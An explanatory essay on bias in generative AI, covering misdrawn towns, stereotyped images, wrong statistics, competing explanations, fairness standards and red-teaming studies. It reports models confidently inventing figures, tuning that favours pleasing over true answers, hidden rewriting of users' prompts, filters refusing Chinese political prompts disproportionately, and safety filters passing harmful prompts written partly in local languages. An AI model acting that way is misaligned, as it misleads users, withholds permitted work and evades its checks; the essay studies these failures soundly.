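# Bias in generative AI that misrepresents communities, places and financial information

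## How generated text and images misrepresent

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, pictures or other material in response to a written request, or prompt. Language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT use, produce text, and image models produce pictures. Both learn patterns from enormous collections of text and images. People now use them on a very large scale, making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Much of this output concerns real communities, places and sums of money, and some of it is wrong.

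Blacksburg, Virginia, is a university town of 44,000 people (WHRO, *AI may have limitations when illustrating smaller, rural cities*, 2026). Junghwan Kim, a geographer at Virginia Tech, asked the image model DALL·E 2 to draw it. He got a small town with mountains in the distance that could have been almost anywhere, and no campus building had Hokie Stone, the local limestone that anyone who has visited would expect (Virginia Tech, 2026).

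*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DALL·E 3. When researchers asked for "a person doing sports in Egypt", the software rewrote the request before generating an image. The new version described a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background.

The third case is Nigeria's total fertility rate, roughly the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. It was 4.8 in 2024, down from 5.3 in 2018, according to Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Information. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight strong language models on official figures of this kind, and none got more than 31% of the questions right.

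### How the models produce words and pictures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it processes vast amounts of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. When a user enters a prompt, the model calculates the probabilities for the next token in the same way. The software picks one token, usually by a draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

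A language model assigns nearly all the probability to "Paris" after the words "The capital of France is", because so many texts continue that way. After "Nigeria's total fertility rate in 2024 was", it may spread the probability over 4.6, 4.8, 5.1, 5.3 and a dozen other values. It still produces one number, in a sentence as fluent as the one about Paris. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces this problem to training, which rewards a plausible continuation of the text whether or not it is true. Researchers call the result a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that a model is more likely to make things up about subjects that are rarer in its training data.

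In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess, rather than answer that they have no reliable figure, because of the way developers grade them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who select for high scores on such tests will end up with models that guess.

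Most recent image models have used a method called diffusion. Engineers add random speckle, or noise, to a training picture in small steps until nothing of the picture remains, then train the model to remove the noise step by step (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, while the prompt steers each step towards images whose captions resembled the prompt. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, dates the method's rise to a paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues on "denoising diffusion".

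OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced an image generator built into the chat model. It is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, each piece conditioned on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces a sentence.

A picture has to show details that a prompt can leave out, such as a house's roof, the weather and the country. *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) was early to point out that prompts are often underspecified and that the model fills in the missing details. These details are the model's defaults. The study also asked participants how well a generated "house" matched the houses around them, which shows whose houses the default resembles.

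### One prompt through a deployed product

People usually use a generative model through a product. The model is one of several components, any of which can introduce a misrepresentation. For example, Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for software developers, uses the prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" to illustrate DALL·E 3, a model retired in March 2026.

The developer gathers training data long before anyone types a prompt. Companies say little about its contents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a newer product, lists publicly available material from the internet, data from partner companies, and data that users, trainers and researchers provide. The company then filters this data, for instance to reduce personal information and keep out sexual material. Any such collection presumably covers Seattle better than Blacksburg.

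After the main training, engineers tune a language model by training it further on examples of instructions carried out well, and then on people's judgements of which answers they prefer. This makes the model far more useful, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that what people like to hear is not always true, and a model can end up giving an invented answer in the style that raters liked. Tuning matters for pictures too, because in many image products a language model handles the next step.

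That step is prompt revision, the automatic rewriting of the user's prompt before the image is generated. In Microsoft's example, it expanded a request for a Seattle skyline into a paragraph, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Microsoft says the step is meant to make images safer, more diverse and higher in quality, and its customers could not switch it off. The additions do little damage here because Seattle has a Space Needle, but the same step put pyramids behind the Egyptian runner.

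Prompt revision continued after DALL·E 3. OpenAI's current developer guide explains that the chat model automatically revises prompts, and gives the example of a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The prompt doesn't specify which animal is wearing the scarf, but the revised version puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". Developers can read the revised text, but as Urman and colleagues note, people using the ordinary web versions typically cannot, so they cannot tell which parts of the picture they asked for.

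Next, the image model generates the picture, with filters applied before and after. In the system OpenAI describes, a language model first checks the request against company policy and may refuse it. A second model monitors everything that goes into the image generator and inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. The categories in OpenAI's published test results include sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. None of them covers accuracy, so the filters let through an inoffensive picture of Seattle with the wrong skyline. Filters can also introduce bias. Urman and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 refused political prompts about China far more often than equivalent prompts about English-speaking countries.

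A chatbot that answers a question about a company's revenue goes through much the same sequence, except that it may answer by recall, using what the model learned in training, or by retrieval, where the product looks up documents and gives them to the model first. Recall can produce a figure that no document ever contained. Retrieval reduces that risk but adds others, since the software may fetch the wrong year's accounts or the model may misread the right ones.

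### Bias and random error

"Bias" here means an error or skew that leans the same way across many outputs, unlike random errors, which scatter. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, since people may call any wrong answer about a group or a place biased.

Suppose a company had revenue of exactly $100 million last year. Ten people ask one chatbot for the figure, ten others ask a second, and all twenty get a wrong number.

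| | Ten answers, in $ million | Average answer | Average size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with scattered errors | 92, 107, 97, 104, 89, 110, 95, 103, 108, 95 | 100 | 6.4 |
| Chatbot with errors that lean high | 104, 109, 106, 111, 103, 108, 107, 105, 105, 106 | 106.4 | 6.4 |

The two chatbots differ only in the direction of their errors. Both would score zero on a test that counted right answers, and they would tie on a test that measured the size of their errors. One chatbot's answers scatter around the true figure, so averaging them would give the truth. The other consistently overestimates, and averaging more of its answers would only make the wrong figure look more certain. Investors who relied on it for a whole sector would overestimate every company at once.

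Scattered errors can still do harm. The person who was told $89 million doesn't have nine other answers to average it with. In an intermediate case, errors about one country scatter evenly but are much more frequent than errors about another, so the burden of wrong figures is uneven even though the figures aren't skewed in one direction.

A single generated image may contain no error even when the system that produced it is biased. An image of a male doctor is accurate, since many doctors are men, but a thousand images of doctors with hardly a woman among them underrepresent women in the profession. *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, an article from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, says representational bias is so hard to spot because the pattern only shows across many images. Researchers therefore rely on audits, which send many controlled prompts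 to a system and measure patterns in the outputs.

### Kinds of misrepresentation

Stereotyping means showing a group or place through a few fixed traits that people commonly associate with it. The research institute bidt reports that Weinmann and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 generated portraits of a "competent" person and 192 of a "warm" one. The "competent" people were significantly more often men, and the ratio was almost reversed for the "warm" people.

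Flattening reduces a varied group or place to a narrow range of features, whether or not those features are stereotypes. It does snow in Finland, but pictures of Finnish offices, elections and family dinners flatten the country if they all show snow outside. Stereotyping is one form of flattening, as when pictures of Egypt always include the pyramids. A system could also flatten a city without using a stereotype, for example by always drawing the same ordinary apartment block.

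Erasure means leaving out a group or place, or replacing its features with generic or foreign ones. A generated image of Blacksburg without its Hokie Stone is a mild example. An outsider would not notice the problem, partly because nothing in the image is insulting to the town.

A model amplifies a skew when its output is more lopsided than the data or population it is compared with. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) compared generated pictures of everyday objects with real photographs. The generated pictures of cars, cooking pots and storefronts for Africa and Southeast Asia often showed rudimentary infrastructure, low-income tools and vibrant colours that the photographs lacked. The models amplified these features relative to the photographs, but the comparison does not show whether they exaggerated their own training data, which may have been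 just as skewed. Scholars disagree about when a skew counts as bias, although bidt observes that gross exaggeration of group differences is generally accepted as bias.

Distorted figures are numbers that are invented, outdated, attached to the wrong thing, or accurate but chosen misleadingly. A chatbot that gave Nigeria's 2024 fertility rate as 5.3 would be using the 2018 figure. A summary that reported a company's record sales but left out its record loss would mislead even if its numbers were accurate.

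### Harm to standing and harm to shares

Researchers distinguish two kinds of harm that can follow. Representational harm concerns whether a group is visible and whether others see it as varied and capable or as a caricature. An image model that draws every surgeon as a man does this kind of harm, because the pictures diminish women as a group even though no particular woman loses a job. Allocative harm concerns who gets money, jobs or services. For example, if a bank's software rejects sound loan applications from one neighbourhood, people there lose money regardless of how others see them. Allocative harm is usually easier to measure because people can count outcomes such as loans.

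Misrepresentation can lead to misallocated resources. WHRO raises the concern that, as more city planners turn to AI, poor depictions of small towns will cause more problems for rural America. The concern is reasonable but so far unconfirmed. The Virginia study asked 129 people how realistic and recognisable the pictures were, and did not trace any planning decision or lost visitor to them. A wrong figure can affect allocation more directly. According to Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Information, the country's minister of state for health called the survey behind the fertility rate "indispensable" for policy and for allocating resources. An official who took the number from a chatbot instead could plan for the wrong number of births.

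### Why people, places and money belong together

When a generative system produces a portrait, a townscape or a revenue figure, it has to fill in missing information, and what it adds depends on sparse records and the system's defaults.

Misrepresentation of places often stems from gaps in the record. Virginia Tech reports that Kim attributes his results to large cities having far more images, media coverage and digital documentation online than small towns. With less material on Blacksburg, the model draws an average small town. Anyone can download Nigeria's official statistics, but Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models absorb them poorly because they sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly running prose. They also cite research on US counties, where models did far better on narrative questions than on numerical ones, so the weakness is not limited to Africa.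 In such cases, models by default produce a plausible number instead of leaving the answer blank.

Depictions of people can be skewed even when there is plenty of data. There is a lot of material about doctors online, for example, but it represents some groups more than others. Prompts for a doctor also usually don't specify sex, age or nationality, so the model fills in those details based on its training data and any instructions the company has added.

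A reader can check an answer about a company's revenue against its accounts, but no document contains the correct picture of an Egyptian to check a generated image against.

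## Five views of the cause and the remedy

Researchers, companies and officials explain these outputs differently, and the remedies they favor depend largely on those explanations. For example, someone might think the Egyptian runner was shown with pyramids behind him because the image model was trained on too few photographs of ordinary Egyptian streets, and so want more of them added. Others who blame the software that rewrites prompts will want the company to change it, and will expect the extra photographs to make little difference.

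The dispute is about where the bias enters, what standard the output should meet, whether newer models do better, whether these outputs change what audiences believe or do, and whether corrections work.

### Coverage

According to the coverage view, models depict a subject badly when few sources document it. Junghwan Kim, who ran the Blacksburg test, told Virginia Tech that if the training data represents smaller cities poorly, the pictures people see may not reflect what those communities are really like.

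One advantage of this view is that it can explain an inaccurate picture of Blacksburg without assuming that anyone dislikes the town. Researchers could test it by comparing two towns of the same size, since the one with more photographs and articles online should get the more accurate picture. The same reasoning would apply to Nigeria's official figures, if models do learn them poorly.

Kim's remedy is to collect more geographically comprehensive datasets and involve local people in development. Long-term residents in his survey criticised the pictures more than newcomers did, which he takes to mean that people with local knowledge are more likely to notice missing details.

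The view is harder to apply to Egypt. The country is photographed often, but presumably a large share of the pictures online show pyramids, and adding more of them would strengthen the cliché. A defender can reply that everyday Egyptian life is thinly covered. That may well be right, but then the amount of data matters less than who collected it and why.

### Design

Urman and colleagues take the design view, writing that "we must audit the system as deployed, not the model alone." Earlier audits looked only at finished pictures, so they could not identify which component had introduced a stereotype. If the system adds a pyramid when it rewrites a user's prompt, an image model that follows instructions will draw one. Removing bias from the image model would then achieve little, and making it follow instructions more closely would make it reproduce the cliché more faithfully. To test this,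 the researchers gave the same image models both original and rewritten prompts, and found that most of the stereotyped details came from the rewriting.

This view is hopeful in practice because a company can edit a rewriting step far more easily than it can correct the imbalance in the world's photographs.

In 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex, and the company suspended its ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He attributed the fault to this tuning and did not mention gaps in the training data.

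Urman and colleagues do not claim that design explains all of the bias. They write that removing stereotyped words from rewritten prompts is necessary but not sufficient, because training data and evaluation methods also need attention, and they leave open whether a fix at the rewriting step would be feasible or enough. The rewriting software added clichés such as pyramids, and similar clichés appeared in all three systems they tested, from two companies. The researchers suspect this is due to shared data and training procedures, so the stereotype may enter the image during rewriting but originate earlier.

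### Structure

The structure view traces the bias to records made long before generative AI. According to Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze* (2026), a few centres in Europe and North America dominated the production of printed maps, gazetteers and encyclopaedias, and institutions in imperial capitals decided which places merited an entry. Digital records built on these sources, and even Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, covers the world very unevenly. A language model assigns a low probability to places with little written about them, so they rarely come up in its answers. Companies have little commercial reason to change this, because the market rewards generic answers over ones that respect local complexity.

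The three geographers call the result the "silicon gaze", after the "male gaze" of feminist film theory, in which the camera shows women as a male viewer would want to see them. They argue that a chatbot also shows the world from particular people's point of view. They trace that view to the training data, the platforms' owners and developers, whom they describe as predominantly male, white and Western.

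Kim sees a gap that someone could fill. Kerche and his co-authors ask why the gap exists and who would control the data that filled it. They want companies to license neglected local archives, with fair payment and community governance. They also want regulators to make companies report performance by geography and to give legal protection to researchers who run awkward tests. Yet they say these measures together would "at best reduce harm and surface blind spots". Local sources help only where local media exist, someone has digitised them and the community agrees to their use. Companies might also learn to score well on the audits without changing who gets seen. Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, conclude that these biases are structural features of generative AI rather than errors that developers can simply correct.

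Others had reached a similar position by studying image models. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a policy brief by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, reported that stereotypes persisted in Stable Diffusion and DALL-E despite attempts to reduce them. It called technical fixes "insufficient" and asked policymakers to support research that takes account of social power.

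The evidence in *The silicon gaze* is an audit of 20.3 million queries sent to one small OpenAI model in the spring of 2025. An audit of that size can show that a bias is widespread but not that it is permanent, so the authors rely on their historical argument for the second claim. The view might also survive any result, since its holders could describe even a large improvement as mere harm reduction. Its most testable implication is probably that poorly documented places should stay well behind rich ones even as models get better at describing both.

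### Accuracy first

Some critics think attempts to correct stereotypes have themselves caused misrepresentation. The US government adopted this position in a July 2025 executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". Its leading example is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to carry out the order and described its aim as reliable outputs free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas".

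The technology analyst Ben Thompson had made a similar case in his newsletter Stratechery in February 2024, during the row over Gemini. He said he could understand a company wanting variety in pictures of "theoretical scenarios". But many of Gemini's pictures concerned actual history, and he wrote that in those cases Google was "creating entirely new realities because it's scared of some bad press". Thompson also quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who pointed out that a request for Vikings was an ordinary use of the product and that Gemini was following its instructions exactly.

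Silver's remark shows how Gemini's pictures differ from the missing limestone in Blacksburg. The limestone was missing because of a gap in the model's knowledge, whereas the pictures followed from the company's decision, on the user's behalf, to show a range of people. However good the intention, a student who wanted to see what Vikings looked like would come away with a false idea.

Raghavan accepted much of this. He wrote that a request for a specific kind of person, or for people in a historical setting, should "absolutely" get an accurate response. He defended variety only for open requests, such as a picture of football players, where users around the world may not want to see a single ethnicity. The remaining disagreement is real but narrower than the political argument suggests. A football player in general has no correct ethnicity, so matching the facts would require first choosing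 a league or country to represent, and the executive order doesn't specify how to choose.

The accuracy standard also counts against stereotypes, such as the pyramids behind the Egyptian runner. They weren't in the prompt, and most sport in Egypt takes place elsewhere.

### Capability

Developers at the large AI companies tend to treat wrong output as an engineering problem. The clearest written case for this view concerns false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue, in the article OpenAI published alongside their paper, that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

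They explain that larger models stop making spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns. No pattern predicts an arbitrary fact such as a pet's birthday, so more training on ordinary text won't remove errors of that kind. (A revenue figure that appears in a single filing is presumably not much easier.) What will help is a model that admits ignorance, and the article compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge:

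| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The newer model was right slightly less often. It improved by guessing less, so its users would get far fewer false figures but no additional correct ones. The article's "straightforward fix" is to change the scoring of the main tests so that they penalize confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty.

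Models need retrieval to supply the facts they lack. *DataGemma* (Ramaswami and Manyika, 2024) introduced Google models that ground their answers in Data Commons, the company's large store of public statistics, to reduce invented figures.

Developers now make the same argument about pictures. Google's *Nano Banana 2*, which announces an image model of that name, says the model uses web search "to more accurately render specific subjects". SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the statement to Naina Raisinghani, a product manager at Google DeepMind. Google's *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* describes a demonstration app, built by the company's developers, that uses online pictures and live weather data to draw the view from a window in places around the world. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a mode that can search the web and reason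 before it draws. By September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) was promising "more accurate content" in pictures that include real-world information.

This is a serious reply to some of the older evidence. Kim tested DALL·E 2, which drew Blacksburg using only what it had learned in training. A system that first looks up photographs of the campus has a good chance of including the limestone. So far, though, the evidence is mostly the companies' descriptions of their own products, and OpenAI's published test results don't cover accuracy.

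Search also requires a request that names something specific to look up, such as "the Virginia Tech campus." Requests for "a house" or "a doctor" don't, and the model's defaults matter most for those requests. An image model also can't easily follow Kalai and colleagues' advice, because a picture of a house needs some kind of roof.

Stereotypes and false statements may not fade together as models improve. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was hopeful about both in July 2023. According to Thurrott, he expected that models "can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction" and suggested building human values and higher-level reasoning into AI. Developers have since built models that reason at length before answering, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to his suggestion about reasoning. The study measured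 implicit bias, or stereotyped associations that appear in indirect tests. Turning on reasoning cut this bias sharply in GPT and Claude models, but the change in Gemini and Llama models was much smaller and not statistically significant. Across all models combined, ten of the fifteen stereotypes tested changed significantly, while the one about skin tone hardly changed.

*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that models sometimes reach a biased answer because they repeat a stereotype or bring in irrelevant information while reasoning. Switching off reasoning made performance worse, so the researchers looked for ways to correct the reasoning instead.

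Two further studies give reason to doubt that progress alone will solve the problem. *AfriStereo* (2025) tested eleven language models for stereotypes about Africans and found that those from 2023 and 2024 were about as biased as older ones, or more so. These were small models, with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems. *StereoTales* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It examined open-ended writing in several languages, and every model it tested produced harmful stereotypes, regardless of size or capability. This doesn't rule out that more capable models produce them less often.

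### What each view predicts

The table gives each view's answers to the disputed questions. An asterisk marks an answer inferred from the view's argument because its proponents have not addressed the question directly.

| View | Where does the bias enter? | What standard should output meet? | Do newer models do better? | Does it affect audiences? | Do corrections work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
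| Coverage | Through gaps in the training data | Residents should recognise their own town | Only where someone has filled the gap* | Yes, people learn about places this way | Yes, if they add local data and local judgement |
| Design | Partly through rewriting and tuning after the main training | The communities shown should help decide | Not unless companies also change the steps around the model* | Probably, since millions of pictures carry the stereotypes* | Partly, if aimed at the step that adds the bias |
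| Structure | Through unequal archives and the firms that build on them | Answers should reflect local accounts, and outsiders should be able to contest them | Somewhat, but poorly documented places stay behind* | Yes, in travel, hiring and investment | They reduce harm but leave the cause in place |
| Accuracy first | Through values that developers build in | The facts and the user's request | Only if developers stop tuning for preferred outcomes* | Yes, people who rely on AI for information get a distorted version | Engineered diversity makes output worse, and removing it helps* |
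| Capability | Through missing knowledge, and tests that reward guessing | True answers, or an admission of uncertainty | Yes | Less and less as errors fall* | Yes, through retrieval and better scoring |

The claims in the column on audiences have the weakest support. None of the studies by the Kim, Urman and Kerche teams measured whether biased output led anyone to believe something false or make a different decision. The executive order assumes that it does.

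The coverage, design and structure views are compatible. Someone could think that an unequal record produced the pyramid cliché, that prompt revision then spreads it across unrelated pictures, and that more material from Egyptians would weaken it. Urman and colleagues accept that training data matters, and Kerche and colleagues recommend gathering local archives. They disagree mostly about what to do first and how much to expect from it.

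The capability view depends on coverage more than the product announcements suggest, because a search engine can only find what someone has put online. Kerche and colleagues raise this objection to retrieval, which they expect to have the same gaps wherever little has been archived. If they are right, web search will help Blacksburg, which has a large university, more than a town of the same size without one.

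Supporters of accuracy first have less in common politically with supporters of design, but both groups object to companies making hidden changes to users' requests. Supporters of accuracy first also agree with supporters of capability on factual questions, since both want a true answer or an admission that there isn't one.

The accuracy-first and structure views are much harder to reconcile. Supporters of both could accept a good national survey as the source for Nigeria's fertility rate. But if someone asks for a picture of an African town in 1900, the only surviving descriptions may come from colonial surveyors. A picture that matched those descriptions would be accurate under the accuracy-first view, but under the structure view it would repeat the surveyors' version of the town.

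## What counts as a fair depiction, and who decides

Anyone who calls a set of generated pictures biased is comparing it with a fairer set, and people disagree about what that set would look like. They usually have one of three standards in mind. Under matching, groups appear as often as they do in the real population. Under equality, every group appears equally often, whatever its share of the population. Under approval, the people depicted accept the pictures as fair.

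### One hundred software developers

Suppose a researcher asks an image model for "a software developer" 100 times and gets 97 men and 3 women. Women make up 20% of the software workforce in her country.

The model shows 3 women in 100 pictures. Matching would require 20, a shortfall of 17 percentage points, and equality would require 50, a shortfall of 47. Approval can't be measured until a panel has looked at the pictures, and the researcher must first decide whether to ask women who write software, women in general or all developers.

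Chance does not plausibly explain the result under either numerical standard. If a model depicted women 20% of the time, fewer than one in a million batches of 100 images would include at most three women.

The standards conflict once the company tries to fix the problem. Suppose a new version draws 35 women. That is 15 points above their share of the workforce and 15 points below equality, so one auditor would report overcorrection and another would ask for more women. A panel might object to how the women are portrayed, for instance if most of the 35 are watching a man type. Counting women wouldn't detect this, because it measures only what bidt calls "representation" (how often a group appears) and not "presentation" (how the pictures portray it).

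### Objections and replies

The main objection to matching pictures to real demographics is that it treats an unequal world as the target. If few women write software partly because girls rarely see women doing it, pictures that match the workforce may help keep the number low. Defenders of matching can reply that pictures of a half-female industry would hide the inequality from people who might want to change it.

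Matching also works less well for individual users than for auditors. Someone who needs an illustration may generate only a few pictures and pick one. Even if a model matched the 20% figure exactly, about 41% of sets of four pictures would contain no woman.

It is also unclear which population the images should match, because the prompt "a software developer" names no country. If, hypothetically, 3% of a model's images of software developers show women, and women hold 20% of software jobs in the user's country but 30% worldwide, the shortfall is either 17 points or 27. An auditor can state which population she used, but an image generator has to produce an image even when the prompt doesn't specify a population.

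Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, ran workshops where people from many countries discussed this problem. A request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced pictures of North American bacon and eggs. Most participants objected, though some accepted that a vague request needs a default, so long as it isn't always Western. Participants suggested showing a range of pictures from different settings, or using the person's location. Location would probably help more with requests about breakfast than with requests made for work, since someone in Lagos may well be illustrating a report about Finland.

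Showing groups in equal numbers avoids the need to choose a reference population, but someone still has to choose the groups. That is fairly easy for men and women, but for nationality it would mean showing as many Icelanders as Indians. Equal numbers also give false pictures of history, as Google's trouble with Gemini showed, so defenders of this approach generally have to limit it to open requests. It has a clear advantage for open requests that have no population to match. No census counts competent people by sex, for example, so equal numbers are the obvious choice for "a competent person".

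An image of a historical scene should match the population that was there. This standard settles how to depict the American Founding Fathers, because their identities are known. It helps less with a crowd in a Roman port, because historians can't say what percentage of the people came from each group, and several different pictures would fit the evidence.

Approval by the people depicted is a flawed standard because they may approve of a flattering falsehood, and no panel can speak for a whole community. Its defenders reply that these people notice errors that outsiders miss and have to live with the results. Two recent projects tested this.

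### PLACES

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited students to find failures in image models, a practice called red teaming. The researchers, many of them at Google, worked with Bayero University in Kano, Nigeria; the University of Cape Coast in Ghana; and two universities in India, one in Mangalore, Karnataka, and one in Phagwara, Punjab. They avoided capitals and the largest Indian cities because people elsewhere have had even less say in AI safety.

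Each university could recruit up to 200 students and 15 supervising staff, with a target of 5,000 prompts over 12 weeks. The students attended workshops on AI harms, then wrote prompts that looked harmless, drawing on local customs and languages. Each prompt produced 12 pictures from a mix of seven models, whose names the students couldn't see. When a student found a harmful picture, they recorded the kind of harm, the group it targeted and how the prompt had led to it, and supervisors checked the submission. The result was 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures.

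Students submitted only failures, so the collection can't show how often the models fail. The research team also discouraged familiar problems and short prompts such as "Indian man", which made the collection more varied but less like ordinary use. The models, which included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, were old.

The most detailed findings come from comments that students wrote when the standard harm categories didn't fit. Nigerian students left very few, so the researchers excluded Nigeria from this part of the analysis. A language model grouped the comments by theme, and two researchers then read and classified them.

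Erasure was the most common problem. Models drew burgers and fries when asked for vada pav, an Indian potato snack, and other regional dishes. They gave the Hindu goddess Saraswati a guitar instead of her veena, a traditional stringed instrument, and illustrated the festival of Diwali with scenes from Holi. When a Ghanaian student asked for "an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", meaning a surgeon from the Ewe people, the result was a white man operating on a sheep.

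Examples of stereotyping included the prompt "Gods worshipped in India", which produced only Hindu images, and "bride in Indian marriage", which produced only North Indian weddings. Counting people in the images by nationality might not reveal the second problem, since every bride was Indian. Students in both Indian regions also reported pictures of children working when the prompt hadn't asked for child labour.

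The most common demeaning pictures showed ordinary streets, homes and workplaces as poor and dirty, sometimes even when the prompt suggested a well-off setting. Others linked Pakistani men and Kashmiris with violence. A request for an American dressed as an Indian produced what one student called a "jungle man".

Some complaints were about manners. A prompt about Indian children greeting their elders with respect produced a handshake, but a student expected the children to touch the elders' feet. In Ghana, a model drew a man waving with his left hand, which people there frown upon. A general test of image quality would probably miss both errors.

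Other complaints are harder to assess because the user asked for the offensive content. One student requested a picture of the Quran with pork, and another requested one of a Hindu man eating beef in front of an elephant god. A model that draws these pictures fails the standard of approval, even though it has followed its instructions exactly. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond.

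They also ran the submitted pictures through ShieldGemma 2, an automatic safety filter, which passed 55.5% of them as safe, including half of those that students had marked as stereotypes. The filter checks for violence, sexual content and dangerous content but has no category for stereotypes, so this is weaker evidence against automatic testing than it looks, and a test built to detect stereotypes might do better.

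The team's check of text filters was a fairer comparison. Many prompts mixed English with a local language, so the researchers translated them fully into English to see whether the verdict changed. One request for a man serving raw pork in a "masjid" passed but was blocked when the word was changed to "mosque". Of the prompts that the ShieldGemma text filter flagged in English, about 39% had passed in their original wording. The filters also made the opposite error, such as flagging a request for a man holding "igiya", which just means rope.

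### How far one community agrees

PLACES gathered complaints from people looking for faults. Kiden and colleagues asked small groups to rate every picture in a fixed set, so their study can show where people from one country disagree.

One research team first planned a standard test based on a long list of cultural features, but dropped the idea after workshop participants, especially experts in cultural studies, warned against a universal checklist. Instead, the team used Google's Gemini to make 312 pictures, running each of 13 prompts three times for each of eight countries. A researcher from each country and two or three other people of the same background wrote down what they expected to see, rated the pictures, and then discussed them.

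The raters saw stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. The Ugandan group judged 60% of its pictures demeaning, compared with 3% for the Nigerian group. The Ugandan group objected partly because the pictures showed only rural, poor settings, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. The Swiss group found every picture stereotypical but none demeaning. They explained that the pictures showed an idealised Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists.

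The Swiss result supports the worry about flattering falsehoods, because a panel can recognise a cliché and not mind it. The Ugandans, by contrast, feared that their pictures would deter tourists.

The researchers measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The average across all questions ranged from 0.53 for Pakistan and 0.42 for Ireland down to 0.01 for South Korea and −0.06 for Nigeria. These figures are rough because each country had only three or four raters, but even the highest shows only moderate agreement.

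The discussions help explain why raters disagreed. Some supposedly Swiss pictures showed Bavarian lederhosen, but only the one Swiss German rater noticed, and the French-speaking Swiss rated the pictures as coherent. Two Nigerian men were satisfied with a picture of a Nigerian, but the group's only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning. In the South Korean group, only the youngest rater objected that faces consistently had double eyelids, which she connected to pressure about appearance.

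Raters agreed most in the Irish and Pakistani groups, each made up of women of similar age. A researcher could therefore raise agreement by recruiting people who resemble each other, but would learn less about the community. Kiden and colleagues recommend publishing who the raters were.

The panels weren't compared with an automatic test, but their discussions revealed problems that their scores hadn't shown. Irish raters gave family pictures fairly good marks for emotional response, but in discussion they complained that many of the families had alcoholic drinks. The repeated pints of Guinness bothered Irish people living abroad more than those at home, because those abroad had heard the same joke used to belittle them.

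### What the US government requires

The July 2025 executive order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". The text in the Federal Register defines "agency" and "LLM" (large language model), but not "neutral" or "ideological dogma". It doesn't specify whether a model departs from neutrality if it draws 3 women among 100 developers, or if it draws 50.

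Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model. So an instruction to vary the people in pictures might be acceptable only if the company discloses it.

Vought's December 2025 guidance repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". The order's leading example was about pictures, but the guidance covers image tools only "where practicable". The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government renews it.

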